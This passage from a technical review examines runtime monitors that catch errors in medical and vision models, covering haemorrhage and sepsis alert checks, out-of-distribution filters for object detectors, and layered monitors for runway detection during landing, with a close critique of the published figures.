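The largest gain is 38.57% in the journal version, published in *npj Digital Medicine* in October 2025, according to Carey's *Stanford AIDE lab proposes radiology AI safety monitoring model*. The gain looks large partly because the starting accuracy is low. At 5% prevalence, only about 46% of the product's "bleed" predictions are right, and correcting the flagged ones raises this to about 63%.

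Fang and colleagues compare the two percentages in each row and conclude that the gain outweighs the false warnings for "bleed" predictions at every prevalence, but for "no bleed" predictions only at 30%. However, the percentages have different bases. The gain is relative to the accuracy of one type of prediction, while the false-warning rates match the counts only if they are shares of all scans.

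Counting scans leads to a different assessment. At 30% prevalence, about half of the flags on "bleed" predictions are false warnings. At 5%, the flags on "no bleed" predictions reveal 37 missed bleeds and produce 140 false warnings, about four for every missed bleed revealed. A hospital could reasonably accept that ratio, since a missed haemorrhage can be fatal and a false warning requires only a closer look at one scan.

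For both types of prediction together, accuracy over all scans would rise from 85.2% to 88.4% at 30% prevalence, from 90.8% to 92.9% at 15%, and from 94.4% to 95.9% at 5%. The monitor would flag between 3% and 5% of scans and catch 21% to 27% of the product's errors, far fewer than the 77% on which at least one sub-model disagreed.

Even these gains depend on radiologists correcting every flagged error. In the Stockholm study, the first radiologist to read each scan, usually a trainee, missed 24 of 176 haemorrhages, and a second radiologist missed 8. Flagged scans are probably harder than average, though a warning might make a radiologist look more carefully. Fang and colleagues did not test how radiologists respond to the flags. Radiologists also read every scan in normal practice, so they might have found some of the bleeds the model missed without a monitor.

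### Training data and number of sub-models

Fang and colleagues tested how large an ensemble needs to be, using two measures that cover all thresholds. The first combines the monitor's precision with the share of errors it catches, and the second combines accuracy on accepted scans with the share of correct predictions the monitor accepts. For the commercial product, the first measure improved as the ensemble grew from one sub-model to four and then levelled off, while the second was still improving at five.

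More training data also helped, up to about 10,000 scans. According to the later policy brief, gains begin to level off at a quarter of the data, or about 4,600 scans. At 5% prevalence, small networks trained on only 918 scans did better than large networks trained on all 18,370. Fang and colleagues suggest that the large networks had adapted too closely to the training data, in which 41% of scans showed a bleed.

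The monitor runs without labels, but each new task requires labelled scans to train another set of sub-models. Fang and colleagues suggest that language models could extract these labels from existing radiology reports. The policy brief reports that the monitor's performance differed by gender, age and race, probably because the training data did not represent all groups well.

### A language model that checks uncertain sepsis alerts

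The five sub-models receive the same scan as the product, so an ambiguous scan can mislead all of them. A second model with different evidence may avoid this problem. COMPOSER, the sepsis predictor that marks unfamiliar cases as indeterminate, uses vital signs, laboratory results and other structured data. Shashikumar, Mohammadi and colleagues (2025), in *Development and prospective implementation of a large language model based system*, combined it with a language model that processes the written notes of doctors and nurses. The combined system, COMPOSER-LLM, works as follows:

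1. A COMPOSER risk score above 0.75 triggers an alert immediately, and one below 0.5 triggers nothing.
2. For scores in between, the system searches the patient's notes for passages about some 50 signs and symptoms. The language model Mixtral 8x7B decides three times whether each sign is present, and the majority answer counts.
3. A calculator ranks severe sepsis against 18 conditions that resemble it, such as heart failure and pulmonary embolism.
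4. The system sends an alert if severe sepsis is among the top five conditions and the language model has found a suspicion of bacterial infection.

The ranking uses Bayes' rule. For each condition D, the calculator multiplies how common D is by the probability of each observed sign in patients with D:

P(D) × P(sign 1 | D) × P(sign 2 | D) × …

Suppose sepsis has a starting probability of 0.1 and heart failure 0.2, and the notes mention fever and breathlessness. If fever occurs in 80% of sepsis patients and breathlessness in 50%, sepsis scores 0.1 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.04. If fever occurs in 10% of heart failure patients and breathlessness in 90%, heart failure scores 0.2 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.018, so sepsis ranks higher.

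Shashikumar and colleagues first tested the system on past records from two emergency departments in San Diego. In May and June 2024 they ran it there in silent mode, processing patients' data in real time without showing staff the alerts. Both tests included only patients whose COMPOSER score had exceeded 0.5 at least once.

| | COMPOSER, past records | COMPOSER-LLM, past records | COMPOSER, silent mode | COMPOSER-LLM, silent mode |
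|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 72.9% | 72.1% | 70.8% | 70.8% |
| Positive predictive value | 22.6% | 52.9% | 25.1% | 58.2% |
| False alarms per patient hour | 0.037 | 0.0087 | 0.034 | 0.0086 |

In silent mode, false alarms fell by 75% with no loss of sensitivity. For 20 such patients, COMPOSER would give a false alarm about every hour and a half, and COMPOSER-LLM about every six hours. Removing three-quarters of the false alarms would raise the positive predictive value by about as much as the table shows, so these figures are consistent with each other, unlike those for the original COMPOSER.

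When Shashikumar and colleagues simply asked the language model whether the patient had sepsis, instead of using it in a structured way, sensitivity on past records fell to 34.4% and positive predictive value was 35.1%.

However, the counting rule favours COMPOSER-LLM. An alert for a patient with sepsis counted as correct if sepsis was among the top five conditions. An alert for a patient without sepsis counted as false only if sepsis ranked first, so the system could send an alert with sepsis ranked third and the study would not count it as a false alarm. The true reduction is probably smaller than 75%, although the published figures don't show by how much.

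Some of the false alarms may still have been useful. Two doctors from the research team reviewed 50 patients with false alarms and agreed that 31 of them had a suspected bacterial infection when the alert went off.

The two departments began using COMPOSER-LLM for real alerts in August 2024. *Integrating a Large Language Model Into Sepsis Predictive Tool Improves Clinical Acceptance* (2026), a conference abstract, compares the next eight months with the 20 months before. The share of alerts that staff answered with "no infection suspected" fell from 25–30% to 18–22%. The median time to antibiotics went from 140 to 112 minutes, but the difference was not statistically significant. The number of alerts rose from about 127 to about 247 a month. If alerts were counted the same way in both periods, staff dismissed more of them each month than before, despite the lower share.

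### How Mayo Clinic monitors its radiology models

Comparing every prediction with those of other models is still far from routine. *State of the AI* (Cook, Klug and colleagues, 2026) describes how Mayo Clinic monitors 17 radiology algorithms that together run more than 10,000 times a week. Mayo developed all of them itself, but the buyer of a sealed product could also track much of what Mayo tracks: how often each algorithm runs, how often it fails, which scanners and settings produced the images, and what users report.

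Simple counts can reveal serious problems. Weekly runs of an algorithm that maps nerve fibres in the brain fell to zero. Someone had changed the description the scanner attaches to its images, so the images no longer reached the algorithm. Before Mayo expanded its monitoring in 2024, the team often learned of such problems from radiologists who were waiting for results.

Other problems became clear only after many cases. An algorithm that outlines arteries in the head and neck often failed on images from a new type of CT scanner. Each failure looked isolated at first, but the annual review traced them to large images and very thin slices. The algorithm processed some of these for more than an hour before it stopped. When it failed, specialists had to draw the outlines by hand, and the median turnaround time rose from 19 minutes to 44. Mayo now keeps such images away from the algorithm while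 developing a new version.

An ensemble like EMM would not have detected either problem, because in both cases the algorithm produced no prediction to check. Run counts don't show whether an individual result is right, so Mayo relies on people for that. For four of the algorithms, radiologists can accept a result, reject it or send it to a specialist for correction.

### What false positives cost radiologists

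The US Department of Veterans Affairs runs a national teleradiology service, in which radiologists read scans from distant hospitals. The service used CINA, an FDA-cleared product that detects brain haemorrhages. *Deep Learning to Detect Intracranial Hemorrhage in a National Teleradiology Program* (2024) measured CINA's performance on 61,704 scans, of which only 2.7% showed a bleed. CINA was right on 92.1% of the scans without a bleed, but because bleeds were so rare, only 21.1% of its positive results were correct (1,192 correct detections and 4,464 false positives). Del Gaizo, Osborne and colleagues (2024) report in *VA National Teleradiology Program Noncontrast Head CT for AI ICH Evaluation (2021–2024)* that CINA returned an error instead of a result on another 5.5% of scans.

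Radiologists took an average of 9 minutes 40 seconds to read a scan with a false positive, compared with 8 minutes 38 seconds for a scan that both they and the product classed as free of bleeding. Over 14 months, the extra minute per scan adds up to about 77 hours. The false positives may not have caused all of the delay, because the calcifications and image artefacts that cause them can also make a scan harder to read. The product did not save time on the other scans either, as normal scans took 8 minutes 25 seconds before it was introduced.

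A monitor like EMM would only partly solve this problem. With the thresholds described above, it flagged about 32% of the Stanford product's false positives and 5% of its correct detections. If it flagged the same proportions at the teleradiology service, hiding every flagged positive result would raise the share of positives that are correct from 21% to about 27%. It would also hide about 60 real haemorrhages that the product had found, so radiologists would still need to review flagged results.

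Del Gaizo, Del Gaizo and Shahoumian later surveyed 65 of the service's radiologists in *Radiologist Perceptions of an AI Tool for Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection in Teleradiology* (2026). The table shows the percentage who agreed with each statement.

| Statement | Agreed |
|---|---|
| False positives are infrequent enough to be acceptable | 18.5% |
| Time spent on false positives outweighs the benefits | 33.8% |
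| The product reduces my reading time | 10.8% |
| The product reduces the risk that I overlook a subtle bleed on a busy shift | 35.4% |
| Frequent false positives make me second-guess my decisions | 30.8% |
| I feel legally vulnerable if I override the product | 32.3% |
| I would recommend continued use | 29.2% |

More than half of the specialists in brain imaging (12 of 23) thought that the time spent on false positives outweighed the benefits, compared with 10 of the 42 other radiologists. Some respondents also complained that results arrived after they had finished their reports. A monitor that runs five more networks could add to this delay.

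The survey also suggests that radiologists might pay little attention to a confidence score. About half trusted the product when it agreed with their own interpretation, but only 2 of the 65 did when it conflicted with their first impression. Flagging a positive result that they already doubt would change little. The monitor might help more by showing strong agreement on a suspected bleed they were about to dismiss, but haemorrhages are so rare in this service that many of those results would still be false.

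## Removing false detections from object detectors

The haemorrhage product gives one answer per scan, but the number of answers an object detector gives varies from image to image. For each object it finds, the detector outputs a *detection*, which consists of a rectangular box, a class such as "pedestrian", and a confidence between 0 and 1. The developer sets a minimum confidence, and the detector discards every detection below it.

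A detector can fail in two ways on an object from a novel class. If it was trained to detect only cars, cyclists and pedestrians, it may report a horse on the road as a pedestrian or miss it entirely. Only the first error leaves a detection for a monitor to flag. A classifier can't make the second error because it assigns a class to every image.

Training encourages detectors to ignore unknown objects because it treats everything without a label as background. *Out-of-Distribution Object Detection in Street Scenes via Synthetic Outlier Exposure* (Ilyas, Mütze et al., 2026) tested an ordinary street-scene detector on RoadObstacle, a set of images with unusual objects on the road. The detector drew boxes around only 142 of the 557 objects. A monitor that checks only those boxes would have missed the other 415 objects, even if it made no mistakes.

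### When a detection counts as correct

A detection is correct if its class is right and its box fits a real object closely enough. Researchers measure this fit by *intersection over union* (IoU), the area shared by the predicted and true boxes divided by the total area they cover.

Suppose a pedestrian's real box is 100 pixels wide and 100 high, and the detector draws a box of the same size 20 pixels too far to the right. The boxes share 8,000 pixels and together cover 12,000, so the IoU is 0.67. The detection is correct if the test requires an IoU of 0.5, but it is a false positive if the test requires 0.7. The pedestrian then also counts as missed, unless another box has an IoU of at least 0.7.

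Researchers usually summarise a detector's accuracy as *mean average precision* (mAP). For each class, they average precision over the recall levels that different confidence thresholds produce, then average the results over the classes.

Raising the minimum confidence is the simplest way to remove false positives, but it also removes some true detections. A more elaborate method is worth using only if it leaves fewer false positives than a higher threshold does at the same recall. This test is stricter than the earlier precision formula for filters, which only requires a method to remove a larger share of false detections than of true ones.

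### Scoring the features of each detection

*Virtual Outlier Synthesis* (VOS) set the benchmark that most later monitors for detectors use. Du, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *VOS*, start from a detector trained on driving images that confidently reports a moose as one of its known classes. They had no images of unknown objects to train on, so they created artificial examples in the detector's feature space:

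1. During training, fit a bell-shaped cloud to the features of each class, as in the Mahalanobis method.
2. Draw random points from these clouds and keep only the least probable ones. These "virtual outliers" lie at the edges of the known classes.
3. Train an extra branch of the network to separate real objects from virtual outliers by their energy.

The energy is −log Σ_k w_k e^{z_k}, which is the usual formula with a learned weight w_k for each class. The weights help when some classes are much more common than others. At run time, the branch gives each detection a probability of being a known object, and the monitor flags detections with a low probability.

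Du and colleagues trained detectors on PASCAL VOC, a collection of everyday photographs, and on BDD100K, a collection of driving images. They took images of unknown objects from MS-COCO and OpenImages. With BDD100K as the known data, the energy score on an ordinary detector had an FPR@95 of 60% on COCO and 55% on OpenImages, and VOS lowered these to 44% and 36%. False detections therefore fell while the monitor accepted the same share of detections on ordinary images. The mAP of VOS was no worse than the ordinary detector's.

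This advantage may partly reflect differences between the image collections. According to a later analysis by Caldarella, Ricci and Aljundi, the advantage largely disappears when the known and unknown objects both come from COCO.

Box monitors need no retraining. *BAM* (2024) applies them to detectors by checking whether the features of each detection lie within the ranges recorded for known objects. (These ranges are also called boxes, but they have nothing to do with the rectangles that the detector draws.)

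The results are weaker on YOLO, a family of fast detectors that find all objects in a single pass. *Mitigating Hallucinations in YOLO-based Object Detection Models* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2025) compared seven scores on a YOLO detector trained on PASCAL VOC. With thresholds set to accept 95% of detections of known objects, the box monitor still accepted 53% of detections on OpenImages. The nearest-neighbour score accepted 54%, softmax confidence 72% and energy 93%.

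### Comparing each detection with similar ones

False detections are hard to remove partly because features depend on more than an object's class. A distant car fills a small rectangle, and the edge of the image may cut off part of a nearby one. A monitor with a single threshold may flag many small or partly visible cars while accepting large unknown objects.

Lee, Park and Kang (2026), in *Box-conditional Hypothesis Testing for Out-of-Distribution Object Detection*, address this with a monitor called PLUM. It tests the hypothesis that a detection covers a known object, in four steps:

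1. Average the features inside the rectangle, using the last layer of the detector's *backbone*, the general image network that comes before the layers built for detection.
2. Compute the Mahalanobis distance to the nearest class mean.
3. Correct the distance for the remaining effect of the rectangle's size.
4. Rank the result against known-class detections of similar size that also touch, or also don't touch, the edge of the image.

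The rank is a conformal p-value, calculated separately for each of eight groups. In one example, the detector labeled a giraffe as a horse with a confidence of 0.96. PLUM gave the giraffe a p-value of 0.002 and a real horse a p-value of 0.92.

Grouping made flag rates much more consistent. On PASCAL VOC, a single threshold meant to flag 5% of ordinary detections flagged between 0.05% and 20.1%, depending on the group. With PLUM, the range was 0.8% to 7.5%. The rate still exceeded 5% for some groups, possibly because the reference detections come from the detector's training images and so may not be exchangeable with new ones.

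The table shows the FPR@95, in percent, for five monitors. SAFE leaves the detector unchanged but trains a small extra network on its features.

| Monitor | VOC known, COCO unknown | VOC known, OpenImages unknown | BDD100K known, COCO unknown | BDD100K known, OpenImages unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Energy | 57 | 60 | 60 | 56 |
| Nearest neighbour | 60 | 61 | 43 | 39 |
| VOS (retrains the detector) | 46 | 54 | 46 | 37 |
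| SAFE | 51 | 24 | 24 | 14 |
| PLUM | 44 | 29 | 24 | 14 |

PLUM beats VOS in every column without changing the detector, but some of its success with VOC and OpenImages may come from differences in image style between the two collections. When Lee, Park and Kang placed rectangles on background regions that contained no detections, PLUM still separated the two collections with an AUROC of 0.735. In the other three pairings, the AUROC was within 0.06 of 0.5, the value expected from guessing.

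Fixing the acceptance rate at 95% is also not quite the same as fixing recall, because this benchmark counts every detection on an ordinary image as one to accept, including the detector's mistakes on known objects. The results show that fewer false detections of unknown objects remain at the same acceptance rate, but not how many true detections the monitor discards.

A monitor with a low FPR@95 still gives many false warnings when unknown objects are rare. The BDD100K test has 206,339 detections on ordinary driving images and 2,382 on COCO images. At the 95% threshold, PLUM would flag about 10,300 of the driving detections and 1,800 of the COCO detections, so only about 15% of its flags would be on novel objects.

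### Faults in the benchmark

He and colleagues found that the benchmark makes monitors look worse than they are. Its OpenImages test set should contain no known objects, but 104 of the 1,852 images do. About 13% of the detections on these supposedly unknown images were known objects, such as cars. The benchmark penalized monitors for correctly accepting these objects, which raised the measured FPR@95 by 9.9 percentage points for the VOC detector and 5.6 for the BDD100K detector.

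An estimated 17% of the ordinary test images in BDD100K and 9% of those in VOC contain at least one unknown object. If the detector reports such an object, the benchmark counts the detection as one to accept, which distorts the 95% threshold.

Unusual examples of known classes also loosen the threshold needed to accept 95% of known objects. Some birds in VOC have such rare shapes or colours that the monitor scores them as less familiar than many unknown objects. Leaving out these unusual objects lowered the nearest-neighbour score's FPR@95 from 54% to 45%. The drop shows that they account for part of the difficulty, but unlike the mislabelled cars, they are labelled correctly, and a monitor with the stricter threshold would reject more of them in use.

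He and colleagues built two new test sets of 1,000 images each, one with unknown objects that resemble the known classes and one with very different objects or empty scenes. They removed images in which another detector found a known object.

### Checking whether a detection is plausible

A monitor can also check whether a detection is plausible without using the features. In *Monitoring Object Detection Abnormalities via Data-Label and Post-Algorithm Abstractions*, Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2021) base this check on the labels of the training images. They divide each image into 54 regions and record, for every class, the regions where its objects appear and their smallest and largest sizes in each region.

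If the cars in one region had sizes between 2.8 and 3.0 in training, the monitor flags a car of size 3.2 there. It also flags a truck in any region where no truck appeared in training. In one test image, the detector mistook a traffic light for a van, and the monitor flagged the detection because no van in that region had been that small in training.

Two more checks compare successive frames. One flags an object that vanishes in the middle of the image, too far from the edge to have left the picture. The other follows each object with a tracking algorithm that ignores its class, then checks whether the class has changed. This second check caught a vehicle that the detector reported as a truck in one frame and a tram in the next.

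Chen and colleagues ran the monitor on five driving scenes from the KITTI collection and checked its flags by hand. They counted a flag as justified if the detector had made the error in question.

| Check | Justified flags | False warnings |
|---|---|---|
| Position | 4 | 0 |
| Size | 42 | 8 |
| Vanished object | 486 | 79 |
| Changed class | 153 | 14 |

Overall, 87% of the flags were justified, but most were for objects the detector had lost. The position and size checks, which are the most relevant to false detections, found only 46 errors. The vanished-object check can catch some ignored objects, but only those the detector has reported at least once.

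These figures don't show whether false positives fell at equal recall, because Chen and colleagues checked only the detections that the monitor flagged and didn't count the errors it accepted. In a separate test with artificial errors, made by randomly changing correct labels, the monitor caught 27 of 34 wrong positions, 47 of 50 wrong sizes and all 180 changed classes. But such errors may be easier to catch than a detector's own mistakes.

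The checks need only the detector's outputs, the images and some labelled training scenes, so they could also work with a product whose internals are secret. Speed is a weakness, mostly because of the tracking. The monitor averaged between 39 and 72 milliseconds per frame and took up to 155 milliseconds.

### Retraining the detector to ignore unknown objects

All these monitors act after the detector has reported an object. He et al. instead retrained the detector to report fewer unknown objects. They asked a language model to suggest objects that resemble each known class without belonging to it. They then collected about 2,000 images of such objects and removed any that contained a known object.

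Next they trained the detector for 20 more passes over its original training data and the new images, with the new objects treated as background. The classification loss is

L = L_known + λ L_similar

where L_similar penalises the detector for reporting any of the new objects, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. At run time, the retrained detector needs no extra computation.

Wu, He and colleagues later extended the study to Faster R-CNN, which proposes regions and then classifies them, and RT-DETR, which is based on a transformer. The table gives the number of false detections on the 1,000 images of unknown objects that resemble known classes. The filter is a nearest-neighbour monitor.

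| Detector and known classes | Original | With filter | Retrained | Retrained, with filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLO, BDD100K | 701 | 363 | 133 | 80 |
| YOLO, VOC | 946 | 443 | 326 | 134 |
| Faster R-CNN, BDD100K | 2,576 | 1,302 | 394 | 207 |
| Faster R-CNN, VOC | 2,150 | 1,332 | 1,201 | 710 |
| RT-DETR, BDD100K | 3,145 | 1,952 | 967 | 525 |
| RT-DETR, VOC | 2,311 | 1,643 | 964 | 386 |

Retraining removed more false detections than the filter in every row, and the two together removed the most. On very different objects, retraining removed more than the filter in five of six comparisons. The exception was Faster R-CNN on VOC, where 596 false detections remained after retraining and 501 after filtering.

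For YOLO on BDD100K, retraining lowered mAP on known objects by about one percentage point, from roughly 26%. Accuracy on small and partly hidden objects barely changed, but it was already very low.

None of these comparisons is at equal recall. The YOLO counts before and after retraining use the same minimum confidence, 0.25, but retraining lowered the detector's average confidence on unknown objects that resemble known ones from 0.46 to 0.29. If confidence on known objects fell too, raising the original detector's minimum confidence might have achieved part of the same reduction. This is unlikely to explain the 81% fall, because the loss in mAP was small, but a direct comparison is needed to confirm that.

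The filter's results for YOLO also look somewhat better than they should. The published error rates imply that its threshold on the retrained detector accepts 95% of known objects only if the unusual ones are excluded. Including them would leave 93 false detections on BDD100K instead of 80, and 185 on VOC instead of 134.

A simpler filter uses the "background" score that Faster R-CNN calculates along with its class scores but normally doesn't use. Wu, He and colleagues discarded every detection whose background score was higher than all its class scores. This raised precision but also removed some correct detections. On VOC, precision rose from 54% to 70% and recall fell from 70% to 65%. On BDD100K, precision rose from 61% to 76% and recall fell from 72% to 64%. Since mAP fell by about one point in both cases, raising the minimum confidence might have worked about as well.

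Retraining can also help fix a known fault. When a detector kept reporting horses as pedestrians, training it on 100 horse images cut these errors on other horse images from over 1,000 to about 300. A monitor that flags such errors while the detector is in use could help a developer find images for retraining.

Some errors remained after both retraining and filtering. The detector still reported a white tiger cub as a cat and a monkey on grass as a bird. He et al. suggest that the monkey error comes from the background, because many birds in the training images appear among greenery.

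### Ignoring an unknown object or reporting it

Whether a detector should ignore a horse depends on how the car uses the detection. He et al. want to prevent emergency braking for pedestrians who aren't there. But if the horse is standing in the road, the car should brake even though the label is wrong. A filter can still report that something unidentified is there. A detector trained to treat the horse as background reports nothing, so the car would need another sensor to find it.

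Ilyas and colleagues trained the detector to report unknown objects as a separate class. They used an image generator to insert unusual objects, such as animals and household items, into street scenes. A second model checked that each object had appeared and drew a rectangle around it. The resulting 10,702 images contained 15,604 artificial unknown objects and 82,197 known ones.

The evaluation compared the retrained detector with VOS and an ordinary detector on real photographs of unknown objects. Every detection by the ordinary detector counted as a report of an unknown object, so a correctly detected car would be a false positive.

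| Test set | Unknown objects | Ordinary: found | Ordinary: false positives | VOS: found | VOS: false positives | Retrained: found | Retrained: false positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoadObstacle | 557 | 142 | 144 | 16 | 17 | 474 | 471 |
| RoadAnomaly | 731 | 445 | 6,772 | 291 | 2,359 | 419 | 1,222 |
| LostAndFound | 1,928 | 553 | 3,932 | 334 | 921 | 1,245 | 2,565 |

The two detectors had the most similar recall on RoadAnomaly, where the retrained detector found 57% of the unknown objects and the ordinary one found 61%. The retrained detector produced 82% fewer false positives, though some of this difference may be due to the counting rule, which disadvantaged the ordinary detector. On LostAndFound, the retrained detector found more than twice as many objects as the ordinary one, with a third fewer false positives.

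VOS found few objects (16 on RoadObstacle) because it can only score what the detector has already reported. A better score, such as PLUM's, would have the same limit.

The retrained detector still produces many false positives. Only half of its reports of unknown objects were correct on RoadObstacle, a third on LostAndFound and a quarter on RoadAnomaly, so a car that braked for every report would often stop unnecessarily.

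Retraining also slightly lowered the detector's mAP on known classes, to 40.6% compared with 42.2% for the ordinary detector. In a per-class comparison, the score for cars fell by 1.2 points, while bicycles fell by 3.5 and trailers by 3.2. Bicycles and trailers were rare in the training data, and the image generator had replaced some of their examples with unknown objects.

A developer can avoid most of this loss by using fewer artificial objects. With a quarter of the altered images, mAP on known classes fell by 0.4 points instead of 1.7. Average precision for unknown objects on RoadObstacle still rose from 12.0% to 46.4%, close to the 48.7% reached with the full set.

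## Combining monitors: runway detection during landing

A vehicle often carries other sensors that can reveal problems a camera image doesn't show, so a developer may want several monitors that use different evidence. Dario and colleagues tried this for vision-based landing, in which software works out an aircraft's position from where the runway appears in a camera image. Their primary model is YOLOv5-n, a small, fast object detector with a single class, "runway".

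The detector's training set contains 6,410 synthetic images of 22 runways, generated with Google Earth Studio. The test set contains 2,212 synthetic images of 79 other runways, with exactly one runway in each image.

### Three monitors in series

When monitors run in series, the system uses a prediction only if every monitor accepts it. Dario and colleagues put three around the detector, in this order:

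1. The *position monitor* checks whether the aircraft is inside the landing cone that defines the operational design domain. Besides the limits on distance and sideways angle, the path must descend at 2.2 to 3.8 degrees, roll and yaw must stay within 10 degrees either way, and pitch must be between 0 and 8 degrees nose-down. In the test, these values came from the dataset instead of from sensors. This monitor should catch images from situations the system was never designed for.
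2. The *image monitor* computes four properties of the whole image: brightness, saturation, entropy (how varied the pixel values are) and the amount of edges. For each property, the researchers fitted a curve to the training images and cut off the extremes, for example at 1%. The monitor flags an image if any property is beyond its limits. It should catch fog, glare and camera faults.
3. The *activation monitor* is a box monitor on the last layer before the detector's output. For each runway the detector reports, it checks whether the activations lie within ranges recorded for correct detections in training. It should catch the detector's own mistakes, including those on ordinary images.

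The image monitor follows *Runtime monitoring of operational design domain to safeguard machine learning components* (Torens, Jünger and colleagues, 2025), which included a flight test.

The position and image monitors run first because they don't need the detector's output, so the system can reject an image before running the detector. The position monitor runs before the image monitor because the training images all come from inside the cone. Reordering the same monitors changes only how much computing the system does, because in any order the system rejects an image that any one of them would flag.

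None of the three monitors is well suited to detecting novel classes. Brightness and edges don't show whether a long grey strip is a runway or a motorway, and Dario and colleagues acknowledge that recognising new content takes more complex methods. Their test included no novel classes, so it measured only how well the monitors find errors.

### Results on ordinary images

An image counted as wrong if the detector missed the runway or reported one that wasn't there. A predicted box had to overlap the true one with an IoU of at least 0.7. By this strict standard, the detector was wrong on 20.2% of the images. Missed runways and false detections count equally, so the results don't show how many false positives the monitors removed.

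The published recall doesn't quite match that error rate. With one runway per image, a recall of 78.1% means the detector missed the runway in 21.9% of images, so at least that many should count as wrong. The researchers may have computed the two figures at different confidence thresholds.

In the table, errors caught are the published safety gain and correct predictions rejected are the published availability cost, both as percentages of all images. The last three columns are calculated from the published table and do not appear in the paper.

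| Monitors | Errors caught | Correct predictions rejected | All images rejected | Share of flags on errors | Accuracy on accepted images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 | – | 79.8% |
| Position | 4.6% | 15.9% | 20.5% | 22.4% | 80.4% |
| Image | 4.1% | 15.0% | 19.1% | 21.5% | 80.1% |
| Activation | 4.0% | 6.6% | 10.6% | 37.7% | 81.9% |
| Position and image | 7.4% | 27.5% | 34.9% | 21.2% | 80.5% |
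| Position and activation | 7.4% | 20.3% | 27.7% | 26.7% | 82.4% |
| Image and activation | 7.1% | 20.2% | 27.3% | 26.0% | 82.0% |
| All three | 9.7% | 31.1% | 40.8% | 23.8% | 82.3% |

Together, the three monitors caught about 215 of the 447 errors but also rejected 688 correct predictions. Accuracy on the accepted images rose by only 2.5 percentage points. Rejecting the same number of images at random would have caught about 182 errors.

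The activation monitor alone provides most of the gain, reaching 81.9% accuracy while rejecting about a quarter as many images as the full set of monitors. Adding the position monitor raises accuracy to 82.4%. Adding the image monitor as well rejects another 13% of all images without improving accuracy.

The position and image monitors had precisions of 22.4% and 21.5%, barely above the base error rate of 20.2%. Each flagged between 400 and 500 images, so these precisions have a standard error of about two percentage points, and either monitor might do no better than chance. The activation monitor's precision of 37.7% is far above what chance could explain.

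The position monitor's result shows that the detector was right on 77.6% of images outside the cone, compared with 80.4% inside, even though all its training images came from inside. Being outside the design domain is therefore a weak predictor of error for this detector.

The image monitor also flagged more images than its design would suggest, at 19.1% of the test set. If the limits cut off 1% of training images at each end of each of the four properties, they would exclude at most about 8% in total. The exact limits may have been stricter, or the fitted curves imperfect, but a likely reason is that the 79 new runways have surroundings that the 22 training runways didn't cover, though the detector still worked in most of them.

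### Whether the monitors catch different errors

Dario and colleagues say that the combination caught nearly as many errors as the sum of those caught by each monitor, and take this as evidence that the three complement each other. The separate gains add up to 12.7% of images, but the combination caught 9.7%.

But monitors that flag images independently of each other would also overlap very little. If monitor i catches a share r_i of the errors, the share that all three miss would be

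(1 − r₁)(1 − r₂)(1 − r₃)

The position monitor caught 22.8% of the errors, the image monitor 20.3% and the activation monitor 19.8%. Independent monitors with these rates would together catch 51%. The actual combination caught 48%, so the monitors overlap about as much as unrelated ones would, and there is no sign that each specialises in errors the others miss.

Availability falls quickly as monitors are added in series. By the same formula, three independent monitors that each give false warnings on 5% of correct predictions would together accept 86% of them, and ten would accept 60%. The three runway monitors gave false warnings on 19.9%, 18.8% and 8.3% of correct predictions, and together they accepted 61%.

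A better way to decide whether to add a monitor is to measure its precision on the images that the others accept. The model was wrong on 19.6% of the images left after the position monitor. The image monitor then rejected a further 14.4% of all images, and the model was wrong on about 19% of those, so the image monitor did no better than random rejection at that point. The activation monitor rejected another 5.9%, and the model was wrong on about 39% of those.

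### Corrupted images

Dario and colleagues then altered every test image with brightening, fog, Gaussian noise and two kinds of blur, each at three levels of severity. They left the position data unchanged, so they tested only the image and activation monitors. The table shows some of the results. The shares rejected and the precisions are again calculated from the published figures, and precision counts a flag as correct if the model made any error.

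| Alteration | Images with errors | Image monitor: rejected | Image monitor: precision | Activation monitor: rejected | Activation monitor: precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness, small | 28.1% | 81.0% | 29% | 15.1% | 44% |
| Fog, small | 24.2% | 40.0% | 22% | 12.6% | 40% |
| Fog, large | 29.3% | 94.7% | 30% | 17.0% | 47% |
| Frosted blur, medium | 38.6% | 19.4% | 31% | 17.0% | 36% |
| Gaussian noise, small | 31.9% | 99.8% | 32% | 15.3% | 25% |
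| Gaussian noise, medium | 60.0% | 100% | 60% | 18.3% | 20% |

Under mild Gaussian noise, the image monitor let no detector errors through because it rejected 99.8% of the images, including almost all of the 68% that the detector got right. In heavy fog it rejected nearly 95%, although the detector was still right on 71%. It hardly responded to medium frosted blur, which caused more errors than the fog did. The monitor flags images based on how much an alteration changes the four properties, which is a poor predictor of how much the alteration harms this detector.

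Dario and colleagues reply that such conditions are relatively rare in practice, so a high rejection rate for abnormal images is acceptable. That is reasonable for the corrupted images. If 1% of images had mild noise, rejecting all of them would discard correct predictions for less than 1% of all images. But the same monitor also unnecessarily rejected 15% of ordinary images, which the reply doesn't address.

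The image monitor is more useful when corrupted and ordinary images are mixed. If one image in ten had medium noise, then based on the published rates, the detector's accuracy would be 75.8% without a monitor, 77.2% on the images the activation monitor accepted and 80.1% on those the image monitor accepted. But the image monitor would reject 27% of all images.

The activation monitor performed worst under medium noise, where the image monitor flags images most readily. It caught only 6% of the errors and flagged 37% of the correct predictions, so accuracy on accepted images fell from 40% to 31%. This is probably because noise often stops the detector from finding any runway. The monitor checks only the activations behind reported runways, so it cannot flag a runway the detector missed. When the detector does find the runway, the noise may push the activations outside their usual ranges and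 cause the monitor to flag a correct prediction.

Dario and colleagues conclude that a system should filter out clearly abnormal images first and leave finer decisions to the activation monitor. A simple check based on the design conditions would also help catch missed runways. The runway should always be fully visible inside the cone, so if the detector finds none, either it has made an error or the image comes from outside the design conditions.

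### Availability as a limit on deployment

Dario and colleagues conclude that availability with their monitors is still too low for safety-critical systems. They chose simple monitors to illustrate the three categories, so better ones may reject fewer correct predictions, but they describe the loss of availability as an open problem for all three categories.

The share of images rejected depends partly on how the aircraft flies. About a fifth of the test images came from outside the cone, but an aircraft on a normal approach might rarely leave it. If it never left, the position monitor would reject nothing. On the test images inside the cone, the activation monitor would raise accuracy from 80.4% to 82.4% and reject about 9% of the images. Adding the image monitor would increase the share rejected to about a quarter without improving accuracy further.

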